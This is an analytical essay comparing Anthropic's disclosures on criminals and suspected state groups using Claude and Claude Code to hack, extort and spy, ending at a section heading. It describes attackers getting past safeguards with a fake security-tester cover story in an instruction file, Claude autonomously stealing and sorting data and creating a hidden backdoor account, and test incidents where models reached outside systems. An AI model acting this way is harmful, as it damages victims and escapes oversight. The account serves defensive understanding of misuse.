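# Anthropic's September 2026 report on Claude and cyberattacks, compared with its earlier disclosures

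## Anthropic's five disclosures and the terms they use

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of AI models that read and write text and computer code. Most people know Claude as a chatbot. Programmers also use it through Claude Code, a tool that takes instructions in ordinary language and can run commands on a computer, so Claude can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Criminals and spies have misused both the chatbot and Claude Code. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigates these cases and works with the larger Safeguards organisation to improve the company's defences.

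Since April 2025 Anthropic has published five documents that describe, among other things, how people used Claude to break into computer systems.

- 23 April 2025: Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) is a collection of four short cases. Two concern hacking (leaked passwords for security cameras, and a novice who built malicious software). The others concern paid political influence and fake job offers. The full title ends in "March 2025", and Anthropic later refers to the report by that month, although it came out in late April.
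- 27 August 2025: Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) is a longer collection, with ten cases in its table of contents. They range from extortion with the help of Claude Code to a bot for romance scams. A summary post by Anthropic (2025) retells three of them.
- 13 November 2025: Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) deals with a single case, a spying operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group.
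- 3 June 2026: Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, present statistics on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.
- 10 September 2026: Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is again a collection, and hacking is one of its seven subjects.

The five documents differ in form, which limits how they can be compared. Only the June study gives percentages across a large number of hacking accounts. Figures from the November 2025 case, such as the share of the work that Claude did, describe one operation. The collections show what some attackers did, in cases Anthropic picked because they were notable. The June study also includes the group from the November report, which Guru and colleagues analyse again, so a total of the actors in all five documents would count at least one of them twice.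 The last four months the June study covers are also the first four of the September report.

### Why the counts differ

News stories disagree on how many of these reports exist. The Associated Press, in a story WDBO ran as *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, called the September 2026 document the company's third report on misuse since March 2025. Anthropic names three predecessors in its opening paragraph, from March, August and November 2025, which makes September the fourth. The AP did not explain its figure, but it may have started counting after the March report, or left out the November one because it follows a single campaign and is not a survey of misuse.

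Neither count includes the June study of banned accounts or Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In that post, published on 23 February, the company accused three Chinese AI laboratories of copying Claude's abilities through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The post is also a disclosure of misuse, but it is not among the five because it does not describe break-ins.

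### What the September 2026 report covers

Vicens and Baptista (2026) reported the publication for Reuters on Thursday 10 September, in *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*. The cases concern activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic gives the length of this period as eight months in the introduction and six in the section on hacking, although the first and last months are the same in both. "Disrupted" means in practice that Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to an operation. It also adjusted its safeguards in each case and, where it thought this appropriate, passed information to authorities and other companies.

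Cyber operations, the company's term for hacking, are one of the report's seven harm areas. The other six are influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons development, and distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of another. News coverage of the report emphasized different areas. Reuters and the AP put biological weapons in their headlines, while *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) and CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* led with hacking.

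The section on hacking covers six groups. One is a Russian espionage operation, and another is a team of Chinese-speaking operators. A third case involves several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money for it. Two other groups sought access to AI services, and the last case is about a lone hacktivist, a hacker with political aims.

All of these actors used models from the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines of Claude. Anthropic found no malicious hacking activity on its newer and more powerful lines, Fable and Mythos, and points to the safeguards on those models, which greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well be part of the reason, but attackers also had less access to these models. The general public cannot use Mythos, and Fable 5 came out only in 2026, so it was available to attackers for just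 part of the period. The finding also covers only activity that Anthropic detected.

The report's one exception involves distillation. Staff at the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. They moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and a model from another American laboratory because they judged the protections there to be weaker. This is some evidence that Fable's safeguards worked. It also suggests that determined users will switch to models they think are less protected, and Opus is one of the model lines that the hackers used.

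### The stages of an intrusion

An invented example helps with the vocabulary. Suppose that somebody wants to make money out of a small chain of veterinary clinics.

The intruder begins with reconnaissance, finding out what the clinics have connected to the internet, such as a booking site, a login page for staff who work from home, and a list of employees. The intruder then breaks in by logging in as a receptionist, who has for years used the same password at work and at an online shop that once had its customers' passwords stolen. The receptionist's account shows only the appointment calendar, so the intruder looks for a way from there to the computer that holds the owners' addresses and payment records. Security specialists call this spread through the network "lateral movement". The intruder then steals the records by copying them to a server elsewhere, which is called "exfiltration".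 Finally, the intruder either threatens to publish the records unless the clinics pay, or sells them. A spy would skip this last stage and try to remain unnoticed.

Guru and colleagues use the common name "killchain" for such a sequence. Every author divides it differently. The August 2025 report splits Anthropic's main extortion case into five phases, one of which is writing malicious software. The November 2025 report has six phases. Because that case was espionage, the last phase is writing up results for other teams rather than collecting a ransom. The September 2026 report lists eight steps for the ShinyHunters affiliates, several of which involve storing and reselling stolen goods. The June study uses the 14 categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The five stages from the clinic example (reconnaissance, break-in, spread, theft, and extortion or sale) are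 coarse, but all of these schemes roughly fit them.

### Agents, vibe hacking and orchestration

An intruder could use Claude at any of these stages the way most people use a chatbot, for example by asking how a certain kind of login page works, reading the answer, and doing the rest by hand.

In the blog post that accompanied its November 2025 report, Anthropic describes agents as systems that can run for long periods and complete complex tasks largely without human intervention. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, with a goal and a set of tools, such as a program that scans a network. The model runs a tool, reads the output, chooses the next step, and continues until it reaches the goal or gets stuck. Claude Code works this way whether the user is repairing a website or stealing data from one.

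Anthropic also uses the term "vibe hacking", which means giving an agent a general goal and leaving it to work out the steps. In the example, the intruder would give the agent the receptionist's password and ask for the customer records, perhaps without ever understanding how the clinics' network is connected. In August 2025 Anthropic applied the term to any use of coding agents to carry out operations on a victim's network. The September 2026 report emphasizes vague goals more clearly.

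Orchestration means organising the work of several agents. If the intruder wants to attack thirty clinic chains at once, software around the model lets a lead agent split the job into parts and hand each part to another agent, so that one scans, one tests passwords and one sorts the stolen files at the same time. The software also saves the results, so the attack can resume the next day where it stopped. Someone has to build or download this software.

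### API keys and indicators of compromise

The clinics' booking site has a chat assistant that runs on Claude. Each time someone asks a question, the site sends it to Anthropic with an API key, a secret code that identifies the clinics as the paying customer. Anthropic bills the clinics for every request sent with that key. An intruder who finds the key can therefore use Claude for other purposes at the clinics' expense, and the activity will at first look like the clinics' own in Anthropic's records.

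After the break-in, a technician searches the clinics' records and finds the address of the server that received the stolen files. This address is an indicator of compromise, a technical trace that other organisations can use to check whether the same intruder has entered their systems. According to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime* (2025), Anthropic did not publish indicators with its August 2025 report but shared them privately with partners and authorities. The ransom notes and instructions in that report are simulations that Anthropic's team wrote after studying the real files. In September 2026 Anthropic published indicators for several of the cases, which Martin counts as an advantage over similar reports from its rival OpenAI. Outsiders can therefore check at least part of the account against their own records, which they could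 not do with the public version of the August cases.

### What Anthropic sees, and how it labels actors

Anthropic can read what a user asks of Claude and what Claude does in response. In its April 2025 report, Anthropic mentions two ways of finding suspicious use among very many conversations. Classifiers are automatic filters that check requests and answers for signs of harm, and other tools summarise large numbers of conversations so that investigators can look for patterns. Anthropic acknowledged in November 2025 that it had visibility only into the use of its own models. If the intruder in the example did the reconnaissance with Claude and the theft with a competitor's model, Anthropic's investigators might know a good deal about the first stage and nothing about the fourth, unless the clinics or another company told them.

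When the team concludes that some activity belongs to one actor, it may assign a GTG ("Generative Threat Group") number. Anthropic uses these numbers as internal labels for actors it has seen abusing AI. Other security companies use their own labels, so one group can have many names. The number of people behind a GTG label varies. GTG-50029 is one person, while GTG-50014 covers several clusters of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates who worked with separate tools.

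In November 2025 Anthropic labeled the Chinese espionage group GTG-1002, and Guru and colleagues kept that label in June 2026. By September the labels had five digits, and Anthropic mentions a previously reported group, GTG-10002, that had built its own autonomous attack framework. The description matches the November group, so GTG-10002 is almost certainly the same group as GTG-1002.

Anthropic also tries to judge "uplift", meaning how much more harm an actor did with AI than the same actor would have done without it. It looks at speed, scale and depth, which in the clinic example would be how quickly the intruder got in, how many chains they attacked, and how far into each network they went. Nobody observed the intruder working without Claude, so an expert has to estimate that half of the comparison, and a claim of large uplift is only as reliable as that estimate.

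### Misuse and evaluation incidents

In all five documents, misuse means something that a person or group does with Claude. Anthropic has also disclosed incidents in which no attacker took part. In September 2026 it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations while the company was testing the models' hacking skills. Anthropic had disclosed three of them on 30 July, after searching roughly 141,000 test transcripts. It later found the fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. That incident dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

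These are evaluation incidents, where the question is why a model went beyond its test, not what a criminal or spy managed to get out of it, as in a case of misuse. Anthropic published on both subjects in September 2026, so a headline from that month about Claude and hacking can refer to either.

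## March and August 2025: lone hackers, ransomware and the extortion of 17 organisations

In both hacking cases in the March 2025 report, people used Claude to write software. Anthropic does not describe Claude entering anyone's computer in either case. In August 2025, the company reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to operate inside the networks of healthcare providers, government bodies and a defence contractor.

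### March 2025: camera passwords and a novice's malware

One actor in the March report wanted to collect leaked logins for security cameras and use them to get in. Owners often connect these cameras to the internet to view the footage from a phone, and a username and password may be the only protection against strangers. The actor drew on commercial services that hold data from past breaches and on private groups that trade "stealer logs", which are files of saved passwords that some malicious programs steal from infected computers and send to their operators. Anthropic classes this as credential stuffing, which means trying leaked logins on many systems to see which ones work. The same method would also work against the receptionist's reused password in the veterinary example.

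Claude rewrote the actor's open-source collection tool to make it easier to maintain, and wrote scripts that gathered the web addresses of possible targets. It also helped build a system for processing posts from the groups that share stealer logs, and improved the search function and the interface. A firm that warns its customers about leaked passwords might ask for similar help. Anthropic acknowledges that some of this work has legitimate uses, but says the full context pointed to unauthorised access. It banned the account, but does not know whether the actor ever got into a camera.

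This actor was already a capable developer, so Claude probably saved time more than it supplied missing skill. The novice in the other case had little formal coding skill and wanted tools for remote access and for doxing (exposing someone's private information to harm them). With Claude's help, a basic toolkit, probably downloaded ready-made, grew into a suite with facial recognition and a scanner for the dark web, the part of the internet reachable only with special software. The novice's program for producing malware (malicious software) grew from a simple script generator into one with a graphical interface and features meant to evade security software and keep hold of an infected computer. Anthropic describes the resulting files as "undetectable" but gives no test results, so the word may only reflect the novice's aim.

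Anthropic had not confirmed that anyone used this malware in the real world either, but that doesn't mean it caused no harm. A program written by Claude can run without Claude, on computers Anthropic can't see. In such cases the company will usually know a lot about how someone made a tool but little about what happened next.

According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, Anthropic detected all of the March report's cases in March 2025. Anthropic could see much more in the extortion case it published four months after that report, because Claude itself was doing the work on the victims' systems.

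### Whom GTG-2002 attacked, and when

GTG-2002 is Anthropic's label for a criminal who stole data from organisations and demanded money for not publishing it. The victims, which Anthropic did not name, included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions, as well as a defence contractor and a financial institution. The hacker seems to have had no special interest in these sectors. Anthropic calls the targeting opportunistic, because the hacker found victims by scanning internet-connected devices and searching public information.

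Almost every account of the case mentions 17 organisations, but the accounts differ on what happened to them. Anthropic's full report describes the operation as "potentially affecting at least 17 distinct organizations", while its summary post says that the hacker "targeted" them. News stories went further and reported that the hacker broke into and extorted all 17. One of Anthropic's simulated documents, a summary of a working session with Claude Code, lists targets that the hacker had abandoned. The safest reading is therefore that at least 17 organisations were attacked. Fewer may have lost data or received a ransom note, though those that did include at least the defence contractor, the financial institution and several healthcare providers.

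Anthropic's accounts also differ on the timing. The full report places the attacks on the 17 organisations within "just the last month". Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic and co-wrote the June 2026 study of banned accounts, told NBC News that the campaign appeared to be the work of one person outside the United States over three months. His remarks are in NBC News Clone's *A hacker used AI to automate an 'unprecedented' cybercrime spree, Anthropic says*, a reformatted copy of the network's story. Both statements can be true if the hacker attacked the 17 organisations in one of those three months, in which case the campaign's total could be higher.

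The Hacker News (2025), a trade publication on computer security, dated Anthropic's disruption of the operation to July 2025. Anthropic says in its November report that it identified the case in June. A few weeks of investigation would not easily explain the gap, because Anthropic also says it banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation. Perhaps it found further accounts later. Either way, the campaign took place in roughly the spring and early summer of 2025.

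### What Claude Code did inside the victims' networks

Claude Code can read a file of standing instructions in every session, which a programmer might use to record how a project is organised. GTG-2002's file contained the hacker's preferred methods, a checklist for each new network and rules for deciding which targets came first. It also contained a cover story that the user was a security tester working under official support contracts. Companies pay such testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, so many of an honest tester's requests look the same as a thief's. The cover story therefore gave Claude an innocent explanation for each request before the hacker made it.

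Anthropic's simulated version of the file also includes a request to communicate in Russian. Anthropic drew no conclusion from this about who the hacker was or where they lived.

For reconnaissance, Claude Code scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways staff use to reach an organisation's internal network from outside. It picked out those that looked vulnerable and sorted the results by country and type of technology. Anthropic reports "high success rates" for this step but gives no figure.

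The evidence on the break-in is less clear. The August report describes Claude Code helping during live intrusions, and Anthropic wrote in November that the hacker began with compromised VPNs that gave access to internal networks. The simulated session summary also mentions access details that the user had supplied. So in at least some of the attacks, the hacker probably had a way in before Claude Code started work on the internal network. Claude Code then mapped the network, found the most important servers and extracted several sets of login details. During the intrusion, it also advised the hacker on how to gain more powerful accounts and spread to other machines.

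Claude Code also wrote malware for the operation. It altered an existing tool so that the antivirus software built into Windows would not recognise it, and disguised other programs as Microsoft products. When the first attempts failed, it came up with alternatives. Anthropic treats this as a problem for defenders in general, because attackers can soon have a new version of a tool that has been blocked.

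The hacker then stole data that included Social Security numbers, bank details, patients' medical information and documents subject to American export controls on defence technology. Claude Code extracted thousands of individual records and organised them by how the hacker could make money from them. Anthropic says Claude also decided which data to take.

This sorting matters a great deal in extortion, because someone who copies an unfamiliar organisation's files must find the few things it would pay to keep private among a large number of spreadsheets, emails and databases. A person would need days to do this, and longer if the files were in a foreign language. A single criminal could hardly do it for many victims at once.

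### How stolen files became ransom demands

In a traditional ransomware attack, a program encrypts the victim's files so the victim can't open them, and the criminals offer to sell the key. An organisation with good backups can restore its files and refuse to pay. GTG-2002 stole data and threatened to publish it instead of encrypting it, and backups don't protect against that threat.

Claude analysed each victim's financial records to work out how much to demand. The demands in the ransom notes ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic says elsewhere in the same report that direct demands occasionally exceeded $500,000.

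Claude also wrote what the report calls "profit plans". Anthropic's simulated example concerns an organisation with donors, and it begins with an inventory of the stolen material: budget figures, cash holdings, salaries by department, and the names and giving history of the donors. It then sets out four ways to make money from this:

- demand payment from the organisation, with the threat of revealing salaries and selling the donor data
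- sell the data to other criminals
- blackmail the larger donors one by one
- combine these, starting with the organisation and falling back on data sales if it refuses

The simulated plan includes an estimated chance of success for the direct demand and estimated prices for the data, and it ends with a recommendation and a timetable. The full report lists the same kinds of options among the things Claude actually produced for the hacker.

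The ransom notes quoted the victim's exact financial figures and number of employees, and included threats tailored to the regulations of the victim's industry. Each gave a deadline of 48 to 72 hours, penalties that rose with delay and a contact address unique to that victim. The notes appeared on victims' screens when their computers started up. In the simulated note to a defence contractor, the hacker threatens to send the files to export-control agencies, tax authorities, competitors and the press, and presents the six-figure demand as a fraction of what the company stands to lose.

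Nobody outside the operation seems to know whether the extortion worked. The NBC story (NBC News Clone) opens by calling the spree the most "lucrative" AI cybercrime operation known, but later says it is unclear how many victims paid or how much the hacker made. Anthropic writes that Claude calculated "optimal ransom amounts", but without any record of payments there is no way to tell whether the amounts were optimal, or even sensible.

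### What was left for the hacker to do

Anthropic has given two rather different accounts of the division of labour in this case. Around the time of the August report, Klein told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", in an interview that OODA Loop excerpted. Three months later, Anthropic wrote that in the same case "humans remained very much in the loop directing operations".

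The descriptions are partly compatible. Claude took part in every stage from the first scan to the ransom note, which is one meaning of "end-to-end", but a person could still have been giving it orders throughout. The emphasis of each description also suited the point Anthropic was making at the time. In August the company was reporting that a model had carried out attacks and not merely advised on them, and in November it was presenting a Chinese espionage campaign as an escalation from the summer.

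The hacker chose to extort victims, wrote the instruction file and its cover story, and in at least some cases supplied the access. The list of abandoned targets suggests that the hacker also directed the work from one victim to another. They probably also dealt with victims who replied and collected any money, since Anthropic does not mention Claude doing either. Claude decided how best to get into a network, what to copy and how to frame the threats. Anthropic stresses that the instruction file only set out preferences and that Claude made tactical and strategic choices beyond it. It did not estimate how much of the work the human did, so the case is hard to rank precisely against later ones.

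Anthropic says a single operator can now achieve the impact of an entire criminal team. That is plausible in this case, given the number of victims and the amount of reading involved, but it is an estimate, like any judgement of how much AI helps an attacker.

Claude also seems to have helped the attacker mainly by saving labour. Anthropic's simulated instruction file covers a range of specialised techniques for attacking corporate networks, and somebody with no background in hacking would have had trouble writing it, unless they had help with that too. OODA Loop quotes Klein comparing "a sophisticated actor" who has AI agents with a team of such actors who don't. If so, GTG-2002 is poor evidence for the August report's other claim, that AI lets people with few technical skills commit advanced crimes.

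Anthropic banned the accounts and began work on a classifier for this type of activity. It declined to tell NBC how the hacker was able to exploit Claude Code so severely. The cover story must be part of the answer, and another part is that the existing automatic filters did not stop the operation. Anthropic's investigators found it by looking for suspicious activity themselves, which the company calls "ad hoc threat hunting".

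### Where the term "vibe hacking" comes from

The phrase is a play on "vibe coding", a term the programmer Andrej Karpathy coined in a post on X in February 2025, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website. Vibe coding means building software by telling an AI model what to make, trying the result and asking for changes, without looking at the code. People who cannot program can do this, but the software is often insecure and hard to maintain.

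Anthropic credits the term "vibe hacking" to security researchers, without naming any. In August it used the term for any hacking done through coding agents, which is broader than "vibe coding" would suggest. The person behind GTG-2002 had written down many of the details that a vibe coder would ignore but, like a vibe coder, was willing to let the model choose the next step and to act on what it produced.

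The August report also describes a case closer to vibe coding, in which a criminal sold software that they apparently could not have written or repaired themselves. Anthropic put that case under a different heading, "no-code malware".

### The ransomware seller

GTG-5004 was based in the United Kingdom and had advertised on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The products were ransomware and the tools that go with it. Anthropic calls the business "ransomware-as-a-service", which is the usual term for an arrangement where one criminal writes the program and others use it against victims. Developers of such services often take a share of each ransom. Anthropic mentions only flat prices here:

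| Product | Price |
|---|---|
| The ransomware program | $400 |
| A full kit, with a control panel for managing victims | $800 |
| A tool that hides Windows programs from antivirus software | $1,200 |

The ransomware encrypted files on a computer's local drives and on any shared network drives it could reach. It deleted Windows recovery copies and had several features for evading security software. A separate program could unlock the files after payment. Anthropic describes the ransomware developing in several phases, from basic encryption to more advanced ways of delivering the malware, as the seller kept giving Claude directions.

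According to Anthropic, the seller did not appear able, without Claude, to write or fix the encryption, the evasion features or the parts that manipulate Windows. The company infers this from the seller's requests, which is reasonable because people who understand a program ask different questions about it from people who do not. But a skilled programmer in a hurry may also have Claude write everything, and Anthropic's hedged wording ("does not appear capable") allows for this possibility.

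If the inference is right, this case supports the claim about unskilled criminals much better than GTG-2002 does. It also suggests that buyers would not need much money or the skill to write ransomware, since they could buy it for $400.

Anthropic says in its summary post that the packages "were sold" to other cybercriminals. The full report documents the advertisements, some with video demonstrations, and describes the seller as successfully marketing the products, but it doesn't identify any buyers or victims or give the number of sales. The seller labelled the products "for educational and research use only", which is hard to believe because they were advertised on a criminal forum. The evidence therefore shows that working ransomware was on offer, and Anthropic refers only to a "potential" for significant harm.

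Another case in the same report comes closer to showing that the malware was used. A Russian-speaking developer who knew Windows well relied on Claude to write malware, some of it disguised as ordinary applications such as Zoom. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with many antivirus programs, within two hours of Claude generating the code. The uploads came from Russia, the United Kingdom and Ukraine, and Anthropic takes them as a sign that the malware may have been in active use. But developers also upload their own malware to see whether antivirus programs catch it, which could account for some of the samples.

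### A Chinese-linked campaign in Vietnam

The earliest case in the series of a state-linked hacker using Claude takes up less than a page of the August report. Over nine months, a Chinese actor used Claude in operations against critical infrastructure in Vietnam. Claude wrote scanning tools, helped crack passwords, analysed reconnaissance results and helped plan how to spread through networks. Anthropic found that the actor had used Claude in 12 of the 14 MITRE ATT&CK categories.

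That count shows that the actor turned to Claude at nearly every stage, but not how much of each stage Claude did. Anthropic describes Claude as an assistant that served as "technical advisor, code developer, security analyst, and operational consultant". The actor was skilled in Windows, Linux, web applications and databases, so did not depend on Claude the way the ransomware seller seems to have.

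Anthropic's two accounts of the outcome differ. In the full report, it says the actor "appears to have compromised" major telecommunications providers, government databases and systems for managing agriculture. In the summary post of the same day, it calls the case "an attempt to compromise Vietnamese telecommunications infrastructure". The full report is more detailed and probably reflects the investigators' view better, but it doesn't present the compromise as certain.

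Anthropic also infers the link to the Chinese state from the actor's working methods, use of Chinese and choice of targets, which matched China's strategic interests in Southeast Asia. It considers intelligence collection the likely purpose and does not name a known group.

The report also describes two North Korean cases. In the larger one, operatives used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at American companies under false identities, earning money for the regime. In the other, hackers who spread malware through fake job offers opened four Claude accounts on 22 October 2024. Anthropic's automatic systems banned two at once, and the hackers abandoned the other two without sending Claude a request. The Vietnam campaign therefore counts as the first state-linked hacking case in which Claude did any work.

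The North Korean hackers used internet addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already published, so an automatic check could recognise them. Investigators had to find the Vietnam campaign by hand, as they did GTG-2002. If the actor used Claude throughout the campaign, that use continued for up to nine months before anyone stopped it. Anthropic has since added detection systems based on both cases.

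### What had changed between March and August

In GTG-2002, Claude ran the tools as well as writing them, which is the most important difference from the March cases. The March actors took code from Claude and used it elsewhere, if they used it at all. The extortionist had Claude Code search networks, copy files and read them. As a result, Anthropic could say much more about harm in August, when it listed the kinds of records the hacker had stolen, than in March, when it had not confirmed any successful use of either hacking tool.

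An earlier operation had also left decisions to Claude. The March report's main case was a commercial influence operation with more than 100 fake social media accounts, in which Claude decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. Anthropic predicted that such semi-autonomous use would grow as agents improved. GTG-2002 extended it to hacking, where Claude's decisions could include which of a hospital's files to steal.

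Some of the cases in the August report began before the March report came out, so the two reports don't show how attackers' activity changed between those months. The ransomware seller was already advertising in January. The Vietnam operation lasted nine months and Anthropic described it in late August, so it must have begun by the end of November 2024 and was well under way by the time of the March report. These cases are new in the August report because Anthropic had not found them earlier, or had not been ready to publish them. Only GTG-2002, which probably began in the spring, is good evidence that attackers changed their methods between the reports.

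GTG-2002 was one of several cases. The ransomware seller and the Russian-speaking developer, like the March novice, used Claude to produce malware that would run without it. Anthropic nevertheless expected operations like GTG-2002 to become increasingly common. In September 2026 it described data theft and extortion by several suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, and in one of their attacks AI agents did nearly all of the work.

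## November 2025: a Chinese espionage campaign run largely by Claude

In mid-September 2025, about three weeks after Anthropic published the GTG-2002 case, one of its automatic detection systems flagged suspicious activity in Claude Code. Investigators found a group using Claude to spy on companies and governments, and labelled it GTG-1002. They spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they found them and notified some of the affected organisations. Anthropic published the case on 13 November.

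Some of the most useful details came out a month later, when Logan Graham testified before two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives on 17 December. Graham leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies what the company's models could do in the wrong hands. The transcript is the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Graham said Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity. That is quick compared with the Vietnam campaign, which may have gone on for nine months.

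### Targets, victims and the link to China

The group attacked roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, and The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reports up to four. The hackers stole sensitive information in some of these intrusions.

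Anthropic did not name the targets. It told the Journal that the hackers had not broken into the US government, but would not say whether they had tried. Other accounts went further. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by saying that the group breached at least 30 organisations, but that is the number it targeted. At the December hearing, Congressman Seth Magaziner spoke of an attack on American organisations. Graham's written testimony mentions only "foreign governments and global companies", though some of those companies may be American.

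Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but gave no reasons in its report. Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets fitted the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. He said the operators also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham also cited lunch breaks and technical evidence from the network that the group used to hide its location.

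Office hours are weak evidence, because other countries share China's time zone and a careful group could imitate them. The overlap in infrastructure would be much stronger evidence, but outsiders can't assess it without the details. SC Media, a trade publication, pointed out that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the attribution. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington told the Journal that China opposes all cyberattacks, and accused the United States of using the issue to smear it. In September 2026, Anthropic called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored". That is weaker than "high confidence", but Anthropic also uses the phrase for other groups in the same report, so the company may not have changed its mind.

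### What Claude did and what people approved

Before attacking anyone, the operators built orchestration software that connected Claude Code to ordinary security tools. Klein told CyberScoop that building it was the hardest part of the system and that people had to do it. Anthropic divides the attacks into six phases.

At the start, a person entered a target, and Claude did very little. The operators deceived Claude about the purpose of the work.

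In the second phase, reconnaissance, Claude worked almost alone. It examined several targets at once, kept information on each one separate and catalogued hundreds of services. At one of the organisations the group breached, it mapped the internal network and picked out the most valuable systems, such as databases. Claude then reported its findings, and Klein says it did not start the next step until a person had reviewed them.

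In the third phase, Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tested whether the code would work. A person had to approve the break-in, but that approval came fairly late in the phase, after Claude had been probing the target's systems.

In the fourth phase, the attack spread through the network. Claude collected login details, tried them on other systems and worked out which accounts gave access to what. A person reviewed the stolen logins, authorised their use and decided whether Claude could enter particularly sensitive systems.

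According to Anthropic, Claude acted most autonomously in the fifth phase, data theft. At one technology company, Claude searched databases, extracted data, looked for proprietary information and sorted it by its value to an intelligence service. In Anthropic's example of such a theft, Claude also created a hidden account, apparently without asking anyone, that would let the group return. A person approved the final choice of data.

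The sixth phase was documentation, which Claude produced throughout the campaign without needing approval. Anthropic has evidence that the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. Those teams would have found a full record of the networks and stolen logins useful.

For two of these phases, Anthropic gives examples with times:

| Example | Claude's work | Operator's work |
|---|---|---|
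| Finding a weakness and breaking in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Searching a database and sorting its contents | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

In the database example, Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether the operator approved the theft itself or only decided which stolen data to keep. Claude downloaded the complete results to a "local system" before the operator approved anything. If that system belonged to the attackers, the data had already left the victim. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, a later catalogue entry on the case, treats the download as preparation for a theft that came after the approval.

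### What the 80–90% figure counts

The best-known claim about the campaign is that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, but Anthropic has described that work in at least four ways. In the full report, Anthropic applied the figure to "tactical" work, and in a blog post published the same day, it applied the figure to the campaign as a whole. In written testimony, Graham applied it to the campaign's tasks and said that in the remaining 10 to 20%, people reviewed Claude's output and directed it. In the spoken version, Graham described the figure as a share of the work that had previously required humans.

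Claude's share of the tasks is different from its share of the work. Suppose an attack consists of 100 tasks. Claude does 85, all simple password tests, and a person does the other 15, which take a week of hard thought. Claude has then done 85% of the tasks but much less of the work in any ordinary sense. In the real campaign, Claude did harder work too, including writing exploit code and analysing stolen data. But Anthropic has not said what it counted as one task, or whether it gave difficult tasks more weight.

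The company says it based the figure on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, so it inferred the division of labour from the traffic to Claude. It does not explain how it turned this evidence into a percentage, or whether a task counts when Claude failed at it or made up the result. It could not see what the operators did away from Claude, so the human share may be higher than the estimate. "Tactical" work presumably excludes choosing the targets, and also building the software, which Klein considered the hardest part.

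Anthropic's own examples suggest a human share well below the 10 to 20% of total effort that it attributes to people. If the shorter times in the table belong together, and the longer ones too, the operator accounts for only 3 to 5% of the total time. Perhaps the operators spent much of their time on work that the examples leave out, such as checking doubtful results, or perhaps Anthropic did not measure effort in hours. Either way, the 80–90% figure is best read as a rough estimate that Claude did most of the hands-on work, and it is too imprecise to compare closely with percentages from other cases.

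Klein and Graham also estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten people without Claude. Graham called the estimate preliminary and cited the 80–90% figure in support, but that figure is a share of tasks and cannot show how many people those tasks would have needed.

The blog post first said that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. On 14 November, Anthropic also corrected this figure to thousands of requests, often several per second. At three requests per second, 5,000 requests would take nearly half an hour, whereas the original wording implied a second or two.

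The corrected rate is still too fast for someone typing by hand, as Anthropic says. It shows that software was sending the requests, but an ordinary script can also send several per second, so it doesn't show who was making the decisions. Anthropic also says that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out in text, and takes this as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen files rather than writing explanations for a person to read. That is reasonable evidence about the data theft, but weaker evidence about the other phases.

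### Four to six decisions per campaign

The other headline figure appears only in the blog post, where Anthropic says that people had to intervene at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". The full report gives no total, but the kinds of decision it lists include choosing the target, approving the break-in, authorising the use of stolen logins, selecting the data to keep and a separate decision about sensitive systems. These five are consistent with the blog post's figure.

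"Campaign" here probably means the attack on a single target, since Anthropic also uses the word that way when it describes Claude working on several targets at once. Thirty complete attacks would then have involved 120 to 180 decisions. The real number must have been lower, because most attempts failed before there were any stolen logins or data to decide about.

The figure also covers only "critical" decisions. Klein told the Journal that people said things like "continue" or "don't continue" at these points, but also asked Claude whether it was sure about a result that looked wrong. One decision point could therefore involve several exchanges. Anthropic has not published how many messages the operators sent, which would more simply show how often they stepped in.

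### The limits Anthropic reported

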